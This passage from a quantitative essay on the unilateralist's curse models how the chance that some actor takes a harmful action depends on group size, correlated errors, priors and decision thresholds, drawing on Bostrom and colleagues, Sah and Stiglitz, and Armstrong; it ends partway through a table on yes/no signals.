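The expected loss is greatest where making the action 1% more harmful makes it 1% less likely that anyone takes it. For one actor, this maximum is 0.17, at V* = −0.75. For five actors it is 0.58, at V* ≈ −1, and for twenty it is 1.14, at V* ≈ −1.4. These figures assume σ = 1, and both the losses and the values of V* scale in proportion to σ.

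The peak moves because a larger group is still likely to act at levels of harm that would deter most single actors. One actor takes a barely harmful action about half the time, and the chance drops steadily as the harm grows. With twenty actors, the chance that at least one acts is still 96.8% at a harm of 1σ, so the expected loss grows almost in proportion to the harm up to that point. Their expected loss is greatest for an action that a single actor would take only 8% of the time. The peak moves slowly, however, and is only at −2.7σ with a thousand actors.

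These results depend on the errors being normally distributed. Under a Cauchy distribution, matched to the normal curve in the middle as before, the chance of a mistake falls only about as fast as the harm grows. The expected loss therefore has no peak and levels off as the harm increases, near 0.21 for one actor and near 4.3 for twenty. A catastrophic action then does at least as much damage on average as a moderately bad one.

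### Missed good actions

Someone who knew V* would get V* from every good action and zero from every bad one. Bostrom and colleagues plot this ideal payoff alongside the payoff from five naive actors. The two curves nearly coincide where V* is positive, because the five actors rarely all decline a good action.

For beneficial actions, five actors' average loss is largest when the action is worth about +0.2. All five decline it 1.3% of the time, for an average loss of 0.0026. For harmful actions, their average loss reaches 0.58, more than two hundred times as large. A single actor's average loss peaks at 0.17 in both cases.

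Four additional actors increase the losses from mistakes but also reduce the losses from missed opportunities. Whether they do more harm than good depends on how many good and bad actions come up.

### Averaging over good and bad actions

The prior is the spread of true values that such actions have before anyone forms an estimate. Bostrom and colleagues work with a normal prior that has mean zero and variance 1, together with noise of σ = 1. Half of all possible actions are then good, and good and bad ones are equally large on average. Averaging the payoff formula over this prior gives:

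| Actors (N) | Gain from good actions | Loss from bad actions | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.058 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.103 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 0.138 | 0.257 |
| 5 | 0.398 | 0.187 | 0.211 |
| 20 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.090 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

One actor and two actors do equally well, even though a second actor nearly doubles the chance of a mistake at V* = −1. Suppose a good action is worth +h and a bad one −h. Because errors are symmetric, an actor has the same chance p of misjudging either action. A second actor changes the outcome only if the first holds back and the second goes ahead. For the good action, the first must be wrong and the second right, which has probability p(1 − p). For the bad action, the first must be right and the second wrong, which has the same probability.

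The second actor therefore adds the good action exactly as often as it adds the bad one. At h = 1, each happens 13.3% of the time. The two actions are equally common under the prior and equally large, so the gain and the loss cancel. This holds for every h, so the tie doesn't depend on σ or on the normal curve. It requires only that the errors and the prior both be symmetric around zero.

The third actor does more harm than good on average. It causes the good action only if it is right when the other two are wrong, which happens 2.1% of the time at h = 1. It causes the bad action if it is wrong when the other two are right, which happens 11.2% of the time. With each further actor, the added good actions become rarer relative to the added bad ones.

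Sah and Stiglitz (1985) reached the same kind of result in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, three decades before the unilateralist's curse was named. They compared two ways for a pair of fallible people to screen projects. In a "polyarchy" either person can accept a project, while in a "hierarchy" both must approve it. The results differ only when the two people disagree, so polyarchy is better exactly when the projects they disagree on are worth accepting on average. Under the symmetric prior, those projects have an average value of zero. Requiring two states to agree before either releases aerosols would therefore also yield 0.282, with fewer harmful releases but more missed beneficial ones.

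If errors have no upper limit, a large enough group takes nearly every action, good or bad. Sah and Stiglitz note the same of a polyarchy with many units. The expected payoff therefore approaches the average of the prior, which is what the group would get by acting on every proposal without evaluating it. Here that average is zero. A hundred actors still have an expected payoff of 0.025, so under this prior the curse erodes the benefit of the actors' judgment but never makes a naive group do worse on average than one that does nothing.

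### How much better could the group do?

With perfect knowledge, the group would take every good action and no bad ones, for an average value of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which no arrangement of fallible actors can exceed.

A fairer comparison is with what the actors know between them. According to Bostrom and colleagues' working paper, their best joint estimate is simply the average of their separate ones. Its error has variance σ²/N. If the five actors in the table pool their estimates and act whenever the average is positive, they obtain

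0.399 / √(1 + σ²/N) = 0.399 / √1.2 = 0.364.

The same formula gives 0.282 for a single actor (N = 1). Two actors who pool their evidence obtain 0.326, and twenty obtain 0.389, more than four times what twenty naive actors obtain from the same evidence.

For five actors, the gap between naive action and perfect knowledge is 0.188. Pooling their estimates would close about four-fifths of this gap. The remaining fifth is not due to the curse but to noise that five estimates cannot remove.

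A majority vote among the five yields a payoff of 0.352, nearly as much as pooling, although each actor reports only a yes or a no. Bostrom and colleagues also find that majority voting comes close to the ideal payoff. They also consider letting only the tallest actor decide. This rule discards four of the five estimates, and height is unrelated to judgment, so the payoff is the same as a single actor's, 0.282. That is still a third more than the 0.211 the five obtain when each is free to act.

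Sah and Stiglitz show that combining the two kinds of screening can bring decisions as close to perfect as one likes, if enough evaluators are available. Suppose there are four teams of three people, and any team may act if all three of its members agree. With σ = 1, an action worth +1 is taken in 97.3% of cases and one worth −1 in 1.6%. A single person would take these actions in 84.1% and 15.9% of cases, respectively. Letting several groups act independently can therefore be fairly safe if each has internal checks. However, twelve evaluators cost more than one, and Sah and Stiglitz regard this cost as what prevents perfect decisions.

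The penalty for extra naive actors also depends on how wide the prior is compared with the noise. If the true values vary much more than the errors in the estimates, most actions are clearly good or clearly bad. With the same prior, going from one actor to five lowers the expected payoff by 9% when σ = 0.5, 25% when σ = 1, and 48% when σ = 2.

### When most actions are bad, or most are good

With the prior's variance and the noise still at 1, about 16% of possible actions are good if the prior is centred on −1, and about 84% are good if it is centred on +1.

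| | Prior centred at −1 | Prior centred at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 actor | −0.020 | 0.980 |
| 2 actors | −0.077 | 1.037 |
| 3 actors | −0.131 | 1.039 |
| 5 actors | −0.220 | 1.031 |
| 20 actors | −0.511 | 1.008 |
| Limit for large groups | −1 | 1 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.083 | 1.083 |

If most actions are bad, extra actors do harm from the start. Even one actor does slightly worse than doing nothing, because naive actors ignore the prior and act on estimates just above zero, although most actions that produce such estimates are bad. An actor who took the prior into account would require a higher estimate. Each additional actor mostly adds harmful actions that the others had rightly declined, and the group does net damage, unlike under the symmetric prior.

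If most actions are good, the second and third actors mainly take good opportunities that earlier actors missed. From the fourth actor on, the payoff falls slowly and never drops below the value of always acting. With normal errors and a normal prior, a second actor helps if the prior mean is above zero and hurts if it is below, again because of the cases where the two actors disagree.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, prove a more general version for a mix of two kinds of project. The best number of people who can each accept a project alone rises as the mix improves and as evaluation gets cheaper. Suppose evaluation is free, good actions are worth +1 and bad ones −1, and σ = 1. If 90% of actions are good, their formula gives an optimum of 2.7, and three naive actors do best. If 99% are good, the best number is only four, because three or four actors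 already take nearly all the good actions and more would mostly add mistakes.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the harms. In the model, this is a claim about the prior. If it is right, even a large group of naive actors does better than a group that never acts, which is a serious objection to a general habit of holding back. But a high average doesn't by itself show that more actors help. Suppose 90% of actions are worth −1 and 10% are worth +20, for an average of 1.1. One actor with σ = 1 obtains 1.86, since a single actor almost never misses an action worth +20. Five actors obtain 1.48, and a very large group obtains 1.1. The rare valuable actions raise the average, but one actor would already take them, so extra actors add only mistakes.

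The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. If the harms are well understood, σ is small compared with them and P is low. Armstrong, by contrast, expects forecasts about extreme risks to differ widely. The disagreement is about how large the errors are in the most dangerous areas, and knowing the average value of unilateral action in ordinary areas would not resolve it.

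### Irreversible actions

The payoff formula counts the full harm of every mistake, as if none could be undone. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse is more severe when an action is irreversible, and we can use the model to calculate the difference. We again use the symmetric prior, but now assume that people recognise and reverse every harmful action and leave good ones in place. The total loss from each harmful action, including any loss from reversing it, is then a tenth of the full harm.

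One actor then obtains 0.335, two obtain 0.375, and three or four obtain 0.381. Twenty obtain 0.368, and an unlimited group obtains 0.359, still more than a single actor. If mistakes can be undone with little lasting damage, it is better to have too many people able to act than only one. An unlimited group does better than one actor as long as reversal keeps the damage below about 17% of the full harm. If the whole harm is permanent, as in the earlier tables, any group of more than two does worse than one actor.

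The assumption that good actions stay in place matters a good deal here. Actors who thought a good action harmful beforehand may still think so afterwards, and may reverse it if they can. Bostrom and colleagues mention this tug-of-war, which would reduce the gains as well as the losses.

Armstrong gives an example in which a lone decision is easy to correct. A researcher screening molecules by computer finds a promising malaria drug, but the program also flags possible side effects. Many rivals are doing similar screening, so the conditions for the curse are present. Armstrong nevertheless thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development test for side effects. Passing on a harmful molecule would lead to some further testing, whereas stopping early could lose a useful drug.

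He takes a similar view of entrepreneurs. Someone whose idea most people consider worthless is probably wrong and should expect to fail, but a market economy depends on such people trying. The argument seems sound if a failed company closes without harming others. It is weaker when the product does lasting damage to others before the company fails, or when the company succeeds with a product that harms people who never bought it.

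Whether anyone will reverse a mistake depends partly on institutions. Armstrong argues that the designer of leaded gasoline should have taken much more care because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to detect and regulate pollution. Popularity can also make an action hard to undo. Armstrong doubts that regulators could withdraw a popular product that a large technology company had given to very many people at once, even if it badly hurt some other group. He therefore thinks large companies should be more cautious than small ones, whose products governments are more likely to regulate away afterwards.

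## What changes when the actors share the same errors?

Almost every calculation so far has treated the actors' errors as independent, but real actors' errors rarely are. In the aerosol example, twenty governments might well rely on the same few climate models and the same temperature records. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that actors in a real case are likely to have information that is not independent, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex. They do not pursue it further. However, the simplest kind of dependence adds only one number to the formula for P.

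Keeping the actors apart does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but common causes, such as the same evidence, can still correlate the votes. If one voter is wrong, the common causes were probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Similarly, twenty governments that never speak to each other can make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence.

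### Limits that hold for any dependence

Suppose each actor has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. Whatever the relation between their errors, P, the chance that at least one of them acts, has a lower and an upper limit. It can't be less than p, because whenever one particular actor goes ahead, somebody does. It can't be more than N times p, because adding up the individual chances counts every case in which somebody acts at least once. A probability also cannot exceed 1, so

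p ≤ P ≤ min(1, Np).

For five actors with V* = −1 and σ = 1, P must lie between 15.9% and 79.3%. If their errors are independent, P is 57.8%. P is at the lower limit if all five errors are identical, since the actors then behave like one. It is at the upper limit if no two actors make the mistake on the same occasion. With seven or more actors, Np is greater than 1 at this level of harm, so only the lower limit constrains P.

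If the actors differ in skill, the lower limit is the largest individual chance of a mistake and the upper limit is the sum of all the individual chances. For the earlier group of four careful actors and one careless one, the limits at V* = −1 are 30.9% and 40.0%. The 36.9% figure, which assumed independence, is therefore off by at most about 6 percentage points, however the actors' errors are related. The range is narrow because most of the risk comes from one actor.

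The limits are also useful when mistakes are rare. For twenty equal actors and V* = −3, the risk lies between 0.135% and 2.70%, and independent errors give 2.67%. For an action this harmful, shared errors could make the risk up to twenty times smaller, but no form of dependence could make it noticeably larger.

### A model with one shared error

To get a single figure for P, one has to specify how the errors are related. Suppose each actor's error has two parts:

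error = σ(√ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · e).

All the actors share Z, which could represent the error in a climate model they all use. Each actor has its own e, which reflects its private evidence and judgment. Z and all the e's are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the total variance at σ², so each actor is as accurate as before. The number ρ is the share of that variance that comes from Z, and also the correlation between any two actors' errors.

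Now hold the shared part fixed at some value z. An actor holds back if its estimate is below zero, which means that its private part satisfies

e < (−V*/σ − √ρ z) / √(1−ρ).

The chance of this is Φ of the right-hand side. The private parts are independent, so the chance that all N actors hold back is that number to the power N. Averaging over all values of z, with φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at z, gives

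P = 1 − ∫ φ(z) Φ((−V*/σ − √ρ z) / √(1−ρ))^N dz.

This integral also appears in multiple testing, where statisticians want the chance that at least one of many tests gives a false alarm. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) splits equally correlated variables into a common and a private part in the same way, and *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) contains the corresponding integral for other distributions as well.

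Once the shared error σ√ρ z is fixed, the actors are like a group with that common bias and less noise. With five actors, V* = −1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, each actor holds back 92.1% of the time if z = 0, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 33.6%. That chance rises to 87.4% if z = 1, because every actor is more optimistic, and falls to 3.9% if z = −1, because every actor is more cautious. Its average over all values of z is 41.4%.

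The table shows P at V* = −1 and σ = 1 for other degrees of correlation:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 47.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

P falls even though no individual has become more accurate. On average, 0.79 of the five actors have a favourable estimate of this harmful action, whatever the correlation. When at least one actor errs, the average number of mistaken actors is 1.4 if the errors are independent and 1.9 if ρ = 0.5. The same average number of mistakes is therefore concentrated in fewer occasions. Additional mistaken actors add no harm in this model, because one is enough to release the aerosols.

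A moderate correlation gives only moderate protection. For twenty actors, raising ρ from 0 to 0.25 lowers P by only 15 percentage points, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 lowers P by 31. Even at ρ = 0.9, P is 33.5%, more than double the figure for a single actor. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, found the same pattern in simulations with small numbers of tests, where the chance of at least one false alarm fell faster at higher correlations.

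The correlation between pairs of actors does not determine P by itself. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, stresses that many different patterns of voting can have the same individual probabilities and the same correlation between each pair of votes, and this is also true of actors' decisions to act or hold back. At ρ = 0.5 and V* = −1, the correlation between two actors' decisions is 0.28, lower than the correlation between their errors. If all the actors rely on a single report and reach the same verdict on 28% of occasions, and judge independently on the rest, each pair of decisions has the same correlation as before. But P is then 46.1% instead of 41.4% for five actors, and 74.2% instead of 65.4% for twenty. To tell such patterns apart, one would need to know how often three or more actors err together. Kaniovski observes that estimating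 these higher-order correlations takes extensive voting data, which will be hard to get for an action that arises only once.

### The equivalent number of independent actors

One can express the effect of correlation as the number of independent actors that would produce the same P. If each errs with probability p, that number is

ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

At V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5, five actors are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones, and twenty to about 6.1.

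The more familiar formula for the equivalent number of independent observations, N / (1 + (N−1)ρ), doesn't apply here because it measures the accuracy of the *average* of N correlated estimates, whereas the *highest* estimate decides whether a harmful action happens. Averaging cancels the private errors and leaves the shared one, so accuracy improves little after the first few estimates. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.7 for five actors and 1.9 for twenty, and it never exceeds 2 however large the group. But private errors keep raising the highest estimate as the group grows. Using 1.9 independent actors in the formula for P would give a 28% chance of aerosol release with twenty states, when the correct figure is 65%.

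The equivalent number also depends on how harmful the action is. For twenty actors with σ = 1:

| True value (V*) | P if independent | P at ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96.8% | 65.4% | 6.1 |
| −2 | 36.9% | 19.6% | 9.5 |
| −3 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 14.2 |

If an action is mildly harmful, a somewhat optimistic shared error is enough to make several actors judge it good at the same time. An actor who mistakes a very harmful action for a good one usually has a large private error as well as a large shared one, and two actors seldom have large private errors on the same occasion. Correlation therefore reduces the effective size of the group least when the action is most harmful.

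This pattern comes from assuming that errors are normally distributed, and it could easily reverse. If the largest errors all have a common source, such as a feedback that every climate model omits, then a disastrous action is hardly more likely with twenty actors than with one.

Geneticists have a similar problem when they test many neighbouring gene variants, which people tend to inherit together. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* reviews several formulas for the "effective number of tests". They start from the eigenvalues of a table of associations, which summarise how far the variants move together. For equal correlations of 0.5, one formula turns five tests into 4 and twenty into 15.25, while another gives 3 and 11. Neither formula accounts for how high the bar is, although the table above shows that the answer depends heavily on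 it. It is safer to compute P from the integral and then convert it to an effective number.

### Very large groups

As long as some private error remains, P still approaches 1 as the number of actors grows. For any fixed value z of the shared error, each actor has some chance of a private error large enough to make it act, so the chance that all of them hold back approaches 0. This holds for every z, so it also holds for the average over z. P stays at p only when ρ = 1.

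However, the probability of a mistaken action approaches certainty much more slowly as actors are added than it does when errors are independent. At V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5, it takes about eight actors instead of four to reach even odds. A hundred actors produce a mistaken action 84% of the time and a thousand 96% of the time, whereas a hundred independent actors would almost certainly produce one. In the remaining 4% of cases, the shared error lowers every estimate so much that even the most optimistic of the thousand actors has an unfavourable one.

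This is consistent with theorems on multiple testing in which the chance of a false alarm falls to zero, because those theorems concern the Bonferroni method, which raises the threshold for every test as the number of tests grows. A naive actor's threshold stays at zero however many others there are. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* proves that, under the Bonferroni method, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to zero as the number of correlated tests grows. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, had shown that for large numbers of tests this chance is at most α(1−ρ), where α is the rate the procedure aims for. *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (2021) mentions 100 million tests as the sort of number needed to bring it close to zero.

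### Votes and pooled estimates

Shared errors make a mistaken action less likely, but they make it more likely that all the actors are mistaken together. At V* = −1, all five actors favour the action 0.01% of the time if their errors are independent and 1.5% of the time if ρ = 0.5. Unanimous support is therefore much weaker evidence for an action when the actors share errors. Because the errors are symmetric, these are also the chances that all five reject an action worth +1, so that nobody takes it. This is rare in both cases, but about 150 times as common at ρ = 0.5.

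A good track record can also mislead when outcomes are correlated. People sometimes defend unilateral action by pointing to the many dissidents and inventors who were later vindicated. Bostrom and colleagues reply in their working paper that this might have been luck. Luck would be unlikely to last through so many independent gambles, but if their outcomes were correlated, they may have amounted to a single large gamble on science and innovation that happened to succeed.

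Shared errors also weaken the usual remedies. The table gives the chance that a group takes an action with V* = −1 under different rules, again with σ = 1:

| Rule | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one of five may act | 57.8% | 41.4% |
| Majority of five | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Average of five estimates | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| Majority or average of a very large group | 0% | 7.9% |

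With independent errors, a majority vote among five actors is about five times as safe as one actor deciding alone. At ρ = 0.5 it is only one and a half times as safe, and adding voters can never bring the risk below 7.9%. In that 7.9% of cases the shared error is greater than the harm, so most actors are wrong and adding voters makes the wrong decision more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for jury theorems in general. Holding the common causes fixed restores independence, but under some of those causes the voters are no longer right more often than wrong.

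In a note on majority voting, Bostrom and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Krishna Ladha for the claim that a certain level of correlation does not reduce a majority's performance. But according to Kaniovski, Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusions survive if the average correlation stays below a limit, which gets tighter as the jury grows. Below the limit, a majority still does better than one voter, but positive correlation makes it less accurate than a majority of independent voters would be. Kaniovski's own first theorem also implies that positive correlation lowers accuracy, and in his model enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size. Under his second theorem, which assumes a different pattern of dependence with the same pairwise correlations, correlation has no effect. Correlation lowers accuracy in the shared-error model, as in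 the first theorem, and common sources of evidence seem a more natural reason for correlation than the special pattern in the second.

Under the symmetric prior used earlier, where good and bad actions are equally common, five naive actors have an expected payoff of 0.211 with independent errors and 0.251 at ρ = 0.5. If they average their estimates instead, correlation lowers the payoff from 0.364 to 0.315. Pooling is still better than acting alone, but its advantage shrinks from 0.153 to 0.065. A group should therefore prefer that its members use the same sources if any of them can act alone, since this reduces the number of chances for a mistake, and separate sources if they vote or pool their estimates.

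Timing may add another problem. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, modelled isolated observers who gather evidence piece by piece and choose between two hypotheses once the evidence is strong enough. At each step, they either all see the same piece or each see a different one. The amount of shared evidence doesn't affect the accuracy of a randomly chosen observer. But when observers share some of the evidence and not all of it, the first to decide is less accurate than an observer working alone, and the loss is greatest when they share about half. If the others are still undecided when the first decides, their private evidence has probably contradicted the shared evidence the first relied on. Early deciders can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones, and a majority vote among the first fifth to decide helps only a little.

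For an irreversible action, this is a reason to distrust whoever moves first. A state that is ready to release aerosols while nineteen others are still studying the matter may be relying on evidence that all twenty have. The result does not translate directly into P, because the first observer to decide may just as well reject the action. Stickler and colleagues also note that when some observers have better information than others, the well-informed ones tend to decide early, and their decisions can be more accurate than later ones.

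### Groups with common sources

The shared-error model treats every pair of actors alike, but real actors often fall into blocs. Suppose the twenty states form four blocs of five. Each bloc uses its own climate model, so errors are identical within a bloc and independent between blocs. There are then only four independent chances of a mistake, and P at V* = −1 is 49.9%. If the members of a bloc share only half of their error variance, P is 41.4% for each bloc and 88.2% for all four together.

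An average correlation can conceal this structure. When errors are identical inside each bloc, 40 of the 190 pairs of states have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.21. If every pair had a correlation of 0.21, P would be 84.5% instead of 49.9%. Counting the separate sources is more useful than averaging the correlations. A new state that adopts its bloc's model without adding its own judgment adds no risk, while one that builds its own model adds as much as any independent actor. If nineteen states relied on one model and the twentieth on another, P would be 29.2%, the same as for two actors.

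*A Condorcet jury theorem for couples* (2016) studies juries made up of independent pairs whose two members are correlated, and proves upper and lower limits on the quality of their majority decisions. For unilateral action, ten couples who always agree are equivalent to ten independent actors, so P is 82.2% at V* = −1.

### Errors that offset each other

Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one actor tends to be too optimistic when another is too pessimistic. This might happen if two schools of forecasters disagree about a quantity and the truth lies between them. At the extreme, if two actors' errors are exact opposites, they never both overrate the action. P at V* = −1 is then 31.7%, which equals the upper limit, 2p, compared with 29.2% for independent errors. The pair would never miss a good action, because at least one of them always overrates it or gets it exactly right.

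Larger groups can't have strong negative correlations between all their members, because two actors who each err in the opposite direction from a third err in the same direction as each other. The lowest correlation all pairs can share is −1/(N−1), or −0.25 for five actors and about −0.05 for twenty. Five actors at this minimum have a P of about 67% at V* = −1, more than the 57.8% for independent errors but well below the upper limit of 79.3%.

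The same five actors would make an excellent committee. Their errors add up to zero, so the average of their estimates is exactly right, and a majority would wrongly approve the action only about 0.2% of the time. Kaniovski likewise finds in his first theorem that negative correlation makes a competent jury more accurate. A panel chosen to balance opposing views is therefore good to consult, but it is dangerous if each member can act alone.

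## How much does a higher bar for acting help?

Naive actors go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. Suppose that each actor instead requires an estimate above a threshold T. An actor now holds back if V* plus its error is no higher than T, which has probability F(T − V*). The chance that at least one of N independent actors goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(T − V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues offer a higher bar for acting as one way to follow their principle of conformity, which asks each actor to become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. Actors could also share their evidence, or defer to a rule such as a majority vote, but raising the bar requires no contact between them.

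The table shows how often at least one of five actors goes ahead, with σ = 1:

| Threshold (T) | Action worth −1 | Action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 57.8% |

Raising T from 0 to 1 prevents about four-fifths of the mistaken actions and loses only 3% of the good ones. Few good actions are lost because each of the five actors still has an even chance of taking the good action at T = 1, and only one needs to. Raising T from 1 to 2 is a much worse tradeoff, since it lowers the chance of a mistaken action by another 10 percentage points but lowers the chance of a good one by 39.

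When V* = −1, a single naive actor acts 15.9% of the time. To keep P at that level, five actors need a threshold of about 0.83 and twenty need about 1.38. With these thresholds, the group of five takes the good action in 98.5% of cases and the group of twenty in 99.98%, compared with 84.1% for the single actor. A larger group with a suitable threshold can therefore be as safe as one actor and miss far fewer opportunities.

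However, five actors using T = 0.83 match a single naive actor only at V* = −1. They take an action worth −0.5 in 38.4% of cases, compared with 30.9% for the single actor, and an action worth −2 in 1.2% of cases, compared with 2.3%. Choosing a threshold therefore means weighing mild mistakes, severe mistakes and missed opportunities against one another, which requires a prior over V*.

### The best common threshold

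Take the symmetric prior again, with mean zero and variance 1, and noise of σ = 1. Suppose all the actors use the same T and consider lowering it slightly. This changes the outcome only if some actor's estimate lies between the new threshold and the old one while everyone else's is below. If actions are worth more than zero on average in those cases, the threshold should come down, and if they are worth less, it should go up. At the best common threshold the average is exactly zero:

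E[V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T] = 0.

For two actors the solution is T = 0.54. An estimate of 0.54 by itself gives V* an expected value of 0.27, halfway between the estimate and zero, because the noise and the prior have equal variances. The other actor's estimate then has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of √1.5, or about 1.22, so it has a 58.7% chance of being below 0.54. Learning that it is below 0.54 lowers the expected value of V* by another 0.27, to zero.

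Bostrom and colleagues reach the same threshold by choosing the T that maximises the expected payoff,

∫ V φ(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV,

where φ is the density of the prior. They report 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The table adds other group sizes and compares the payoffs with those of naive actors and of actors who pool their estimates:

| Actors (N) | Best threshold | Payoff at best threshold | Naive payoff | Pooled payoff |
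|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.308 | 0.282 | 0.326 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.327 | 0.233 | 0.357 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.332 | 0.211 | 0.364 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 0.354 | 0.090 | 0.389 |

Unlike the naive payoff, the payoff at the best threshold keeps rising as the group grows, so extra actors become an advantage. Without communicating, five actors obtain about four-fifths of what they would gain by pooling their estimates. On average over this prior, they also obtain about 18% more than the tallest actor would alone, although Bostrom and colleagues remark that letting the tallest actor decide comes close to the threshold method.

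The condition for the best threshold is the counterpart of bid shading, the practice of bidding below one's own estimate to allow for the winner's curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe it as valuing the action on the assumption that one's own estimate is the highest. The formula they print for this step can't work because it averages over the actor's own estimate. Each of N similar actors has a 1/N chance of having the highest estimate whatever V* is, so having the highest estimate is evidence about V* only when combined with the estimate's actual value. For example, an actor who learns that its estimate of 0.5 is the highest of twenty should lower its expectation of V*, because the other nineteen estimates were lower still.

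### Updating on the prior is not enough

Pulling each estimate towards the average value of such actions is sound statistical practice, but it corrects a different error from the one behind the curse. Under the symmetric prior it halves every estimate, so positive estimates stay positive. Each actor goes ahead in exactly the same cases as before, and five actors still obtain 0.211.

The correction does change behaviour if most actions are bad. With a prior centred on −1, an estimate x implies an expected value of (x − 1)/2, so an actor who takes the prior into account goes ahead only if x is above 1. This raises a single actor's payoff from −0.020 to 0.025. For five actors, the same threshold raises the payoff from −0.220 to 0.015, which is still lower than the single actor's. The best common threshold for five actors is about 1.62, which raises their payoff to 0.043, more than the single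 actor's.

The additional 0.62 corrects for selection. An actor who always decides alone only needs to account for the prior, but in a group the same estimate is too optimistic when everyone else has declined.

Imagining a vote has a similar problem. One norm Bostrom and colleagues suggest is to act only if a majority of those able to act would probably be in favour. Under the symmetric prior, an actor with an estimate of 0.5 should expect the others' estimates to centre on 0.25, and therefore a majority in favour. An actor with any positive estimate should also expect a majority in favour, so the norm would not change a naive group's behaviour. Bostrom and colleagues add that the most favourable actors must realise they are at the optimistic end, but in the model an actor cannot know this from its own estimate and the prior alone.

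### Why a rational actor would keep to the threshold

A rational actor considers what it would mean if nobody else acted, because its own decision matters only in that case. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to actors who simply judge an action good or bad. If all the others follow their own judgments and none of them acts, they must all think the action bad, so a lone supporter should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way and never acts, the others' inaction is no evidence of what they think, so the supporter should act after all. The reasoning is consistent only under a rule that makes the others' inaction informative but not overwhelming evidence.

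Armstrong's theorem shows that when identical actors who can't communicate all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the result by abandoning it alone, which makes the strategy a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that the expected payoff is linear in each actor's own strategy. A small change by one of n actors therefore has one nth of the effect of the same change by all of them. No change by everyone improves on the best common strategy, so no small change by one actor does either, and linearity extends this to large changes.

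So an actor who cares about the common good has no reason to depart from the rule, even if nobody can enforce it. But the theorem assumes that the others follow the rule too. An actor among four naive ones should require an estimate of about 3.3 under the symmetric prior, because four refusals at a threshold of zero are strong evidence against the action. Such an actor hardly ever goes ahead, so one person's careful reasoning gains very little by itself, and the group's payoff is about 0.233, the same as for four naive actors.

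The result is better in the reverse case, where four actors use a threshold of 1.13 and the fifth is naive. The payoff drops from 0.332 to 0.306, which is still better than one actor deciding alone. The chance of a mistaken action at V* = −1 worsens more, rising from 8.0% to 21.3%.

Armstrong also points out that the best *common* strategy need not be the best possible arrangement. Actors with different roles could plausibly do better, although they would need a way to agree on their roles. This matters a good deal when the actors' evidence is crude.

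### Yes/no signals

Suppose each actor receives either a favourable or an unfavourable signal, which is right 75% of the time. Good and bad actions are equally common, and wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly holding back. If the action is bad, at least one of fifteen naive actors will get a favourable signal and act 98.7% of the time. The group almost never misses a good action, so it is wrong in 49.3% of all cases, about as often as if it had tossed a coin.

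Actors who receive only a yes/no signal can't set a higher threshold, because all favourable signals are equally strong. They can be more cautious only by acting on a favourable signal some of the time, at random. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues use this 75% example and observe that the probability of acting should fall as the number of actors rises.

To find that probability, call the signal's accuracy p and the chance of acting on a favourable signal g. An actor randomises only if acting and holding back are equally good in the one case that matters, when it has a favourable signal and nobody else has acted. If the action is good, each of the others fails to act with probability 1 − pg, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − (1 − p)g. The good and bad explanations of what the actor has observed must be equally likely, so

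p(1 − pg)^(N−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)g)^(N−1).

Solving for g gives

g = (r − 1) / (p(1 + r) − 1), where r = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(N−1)).

This is the formula in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* for the case where both kinds of mistake cost the same. With fifteen actors and 75% accuracy, r is 1.082 and g is 14.5%. The table gives the results for other groups:

| Actors | Act on a favourable signal | Bad actions taken | Good actions missed | All errors |
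|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
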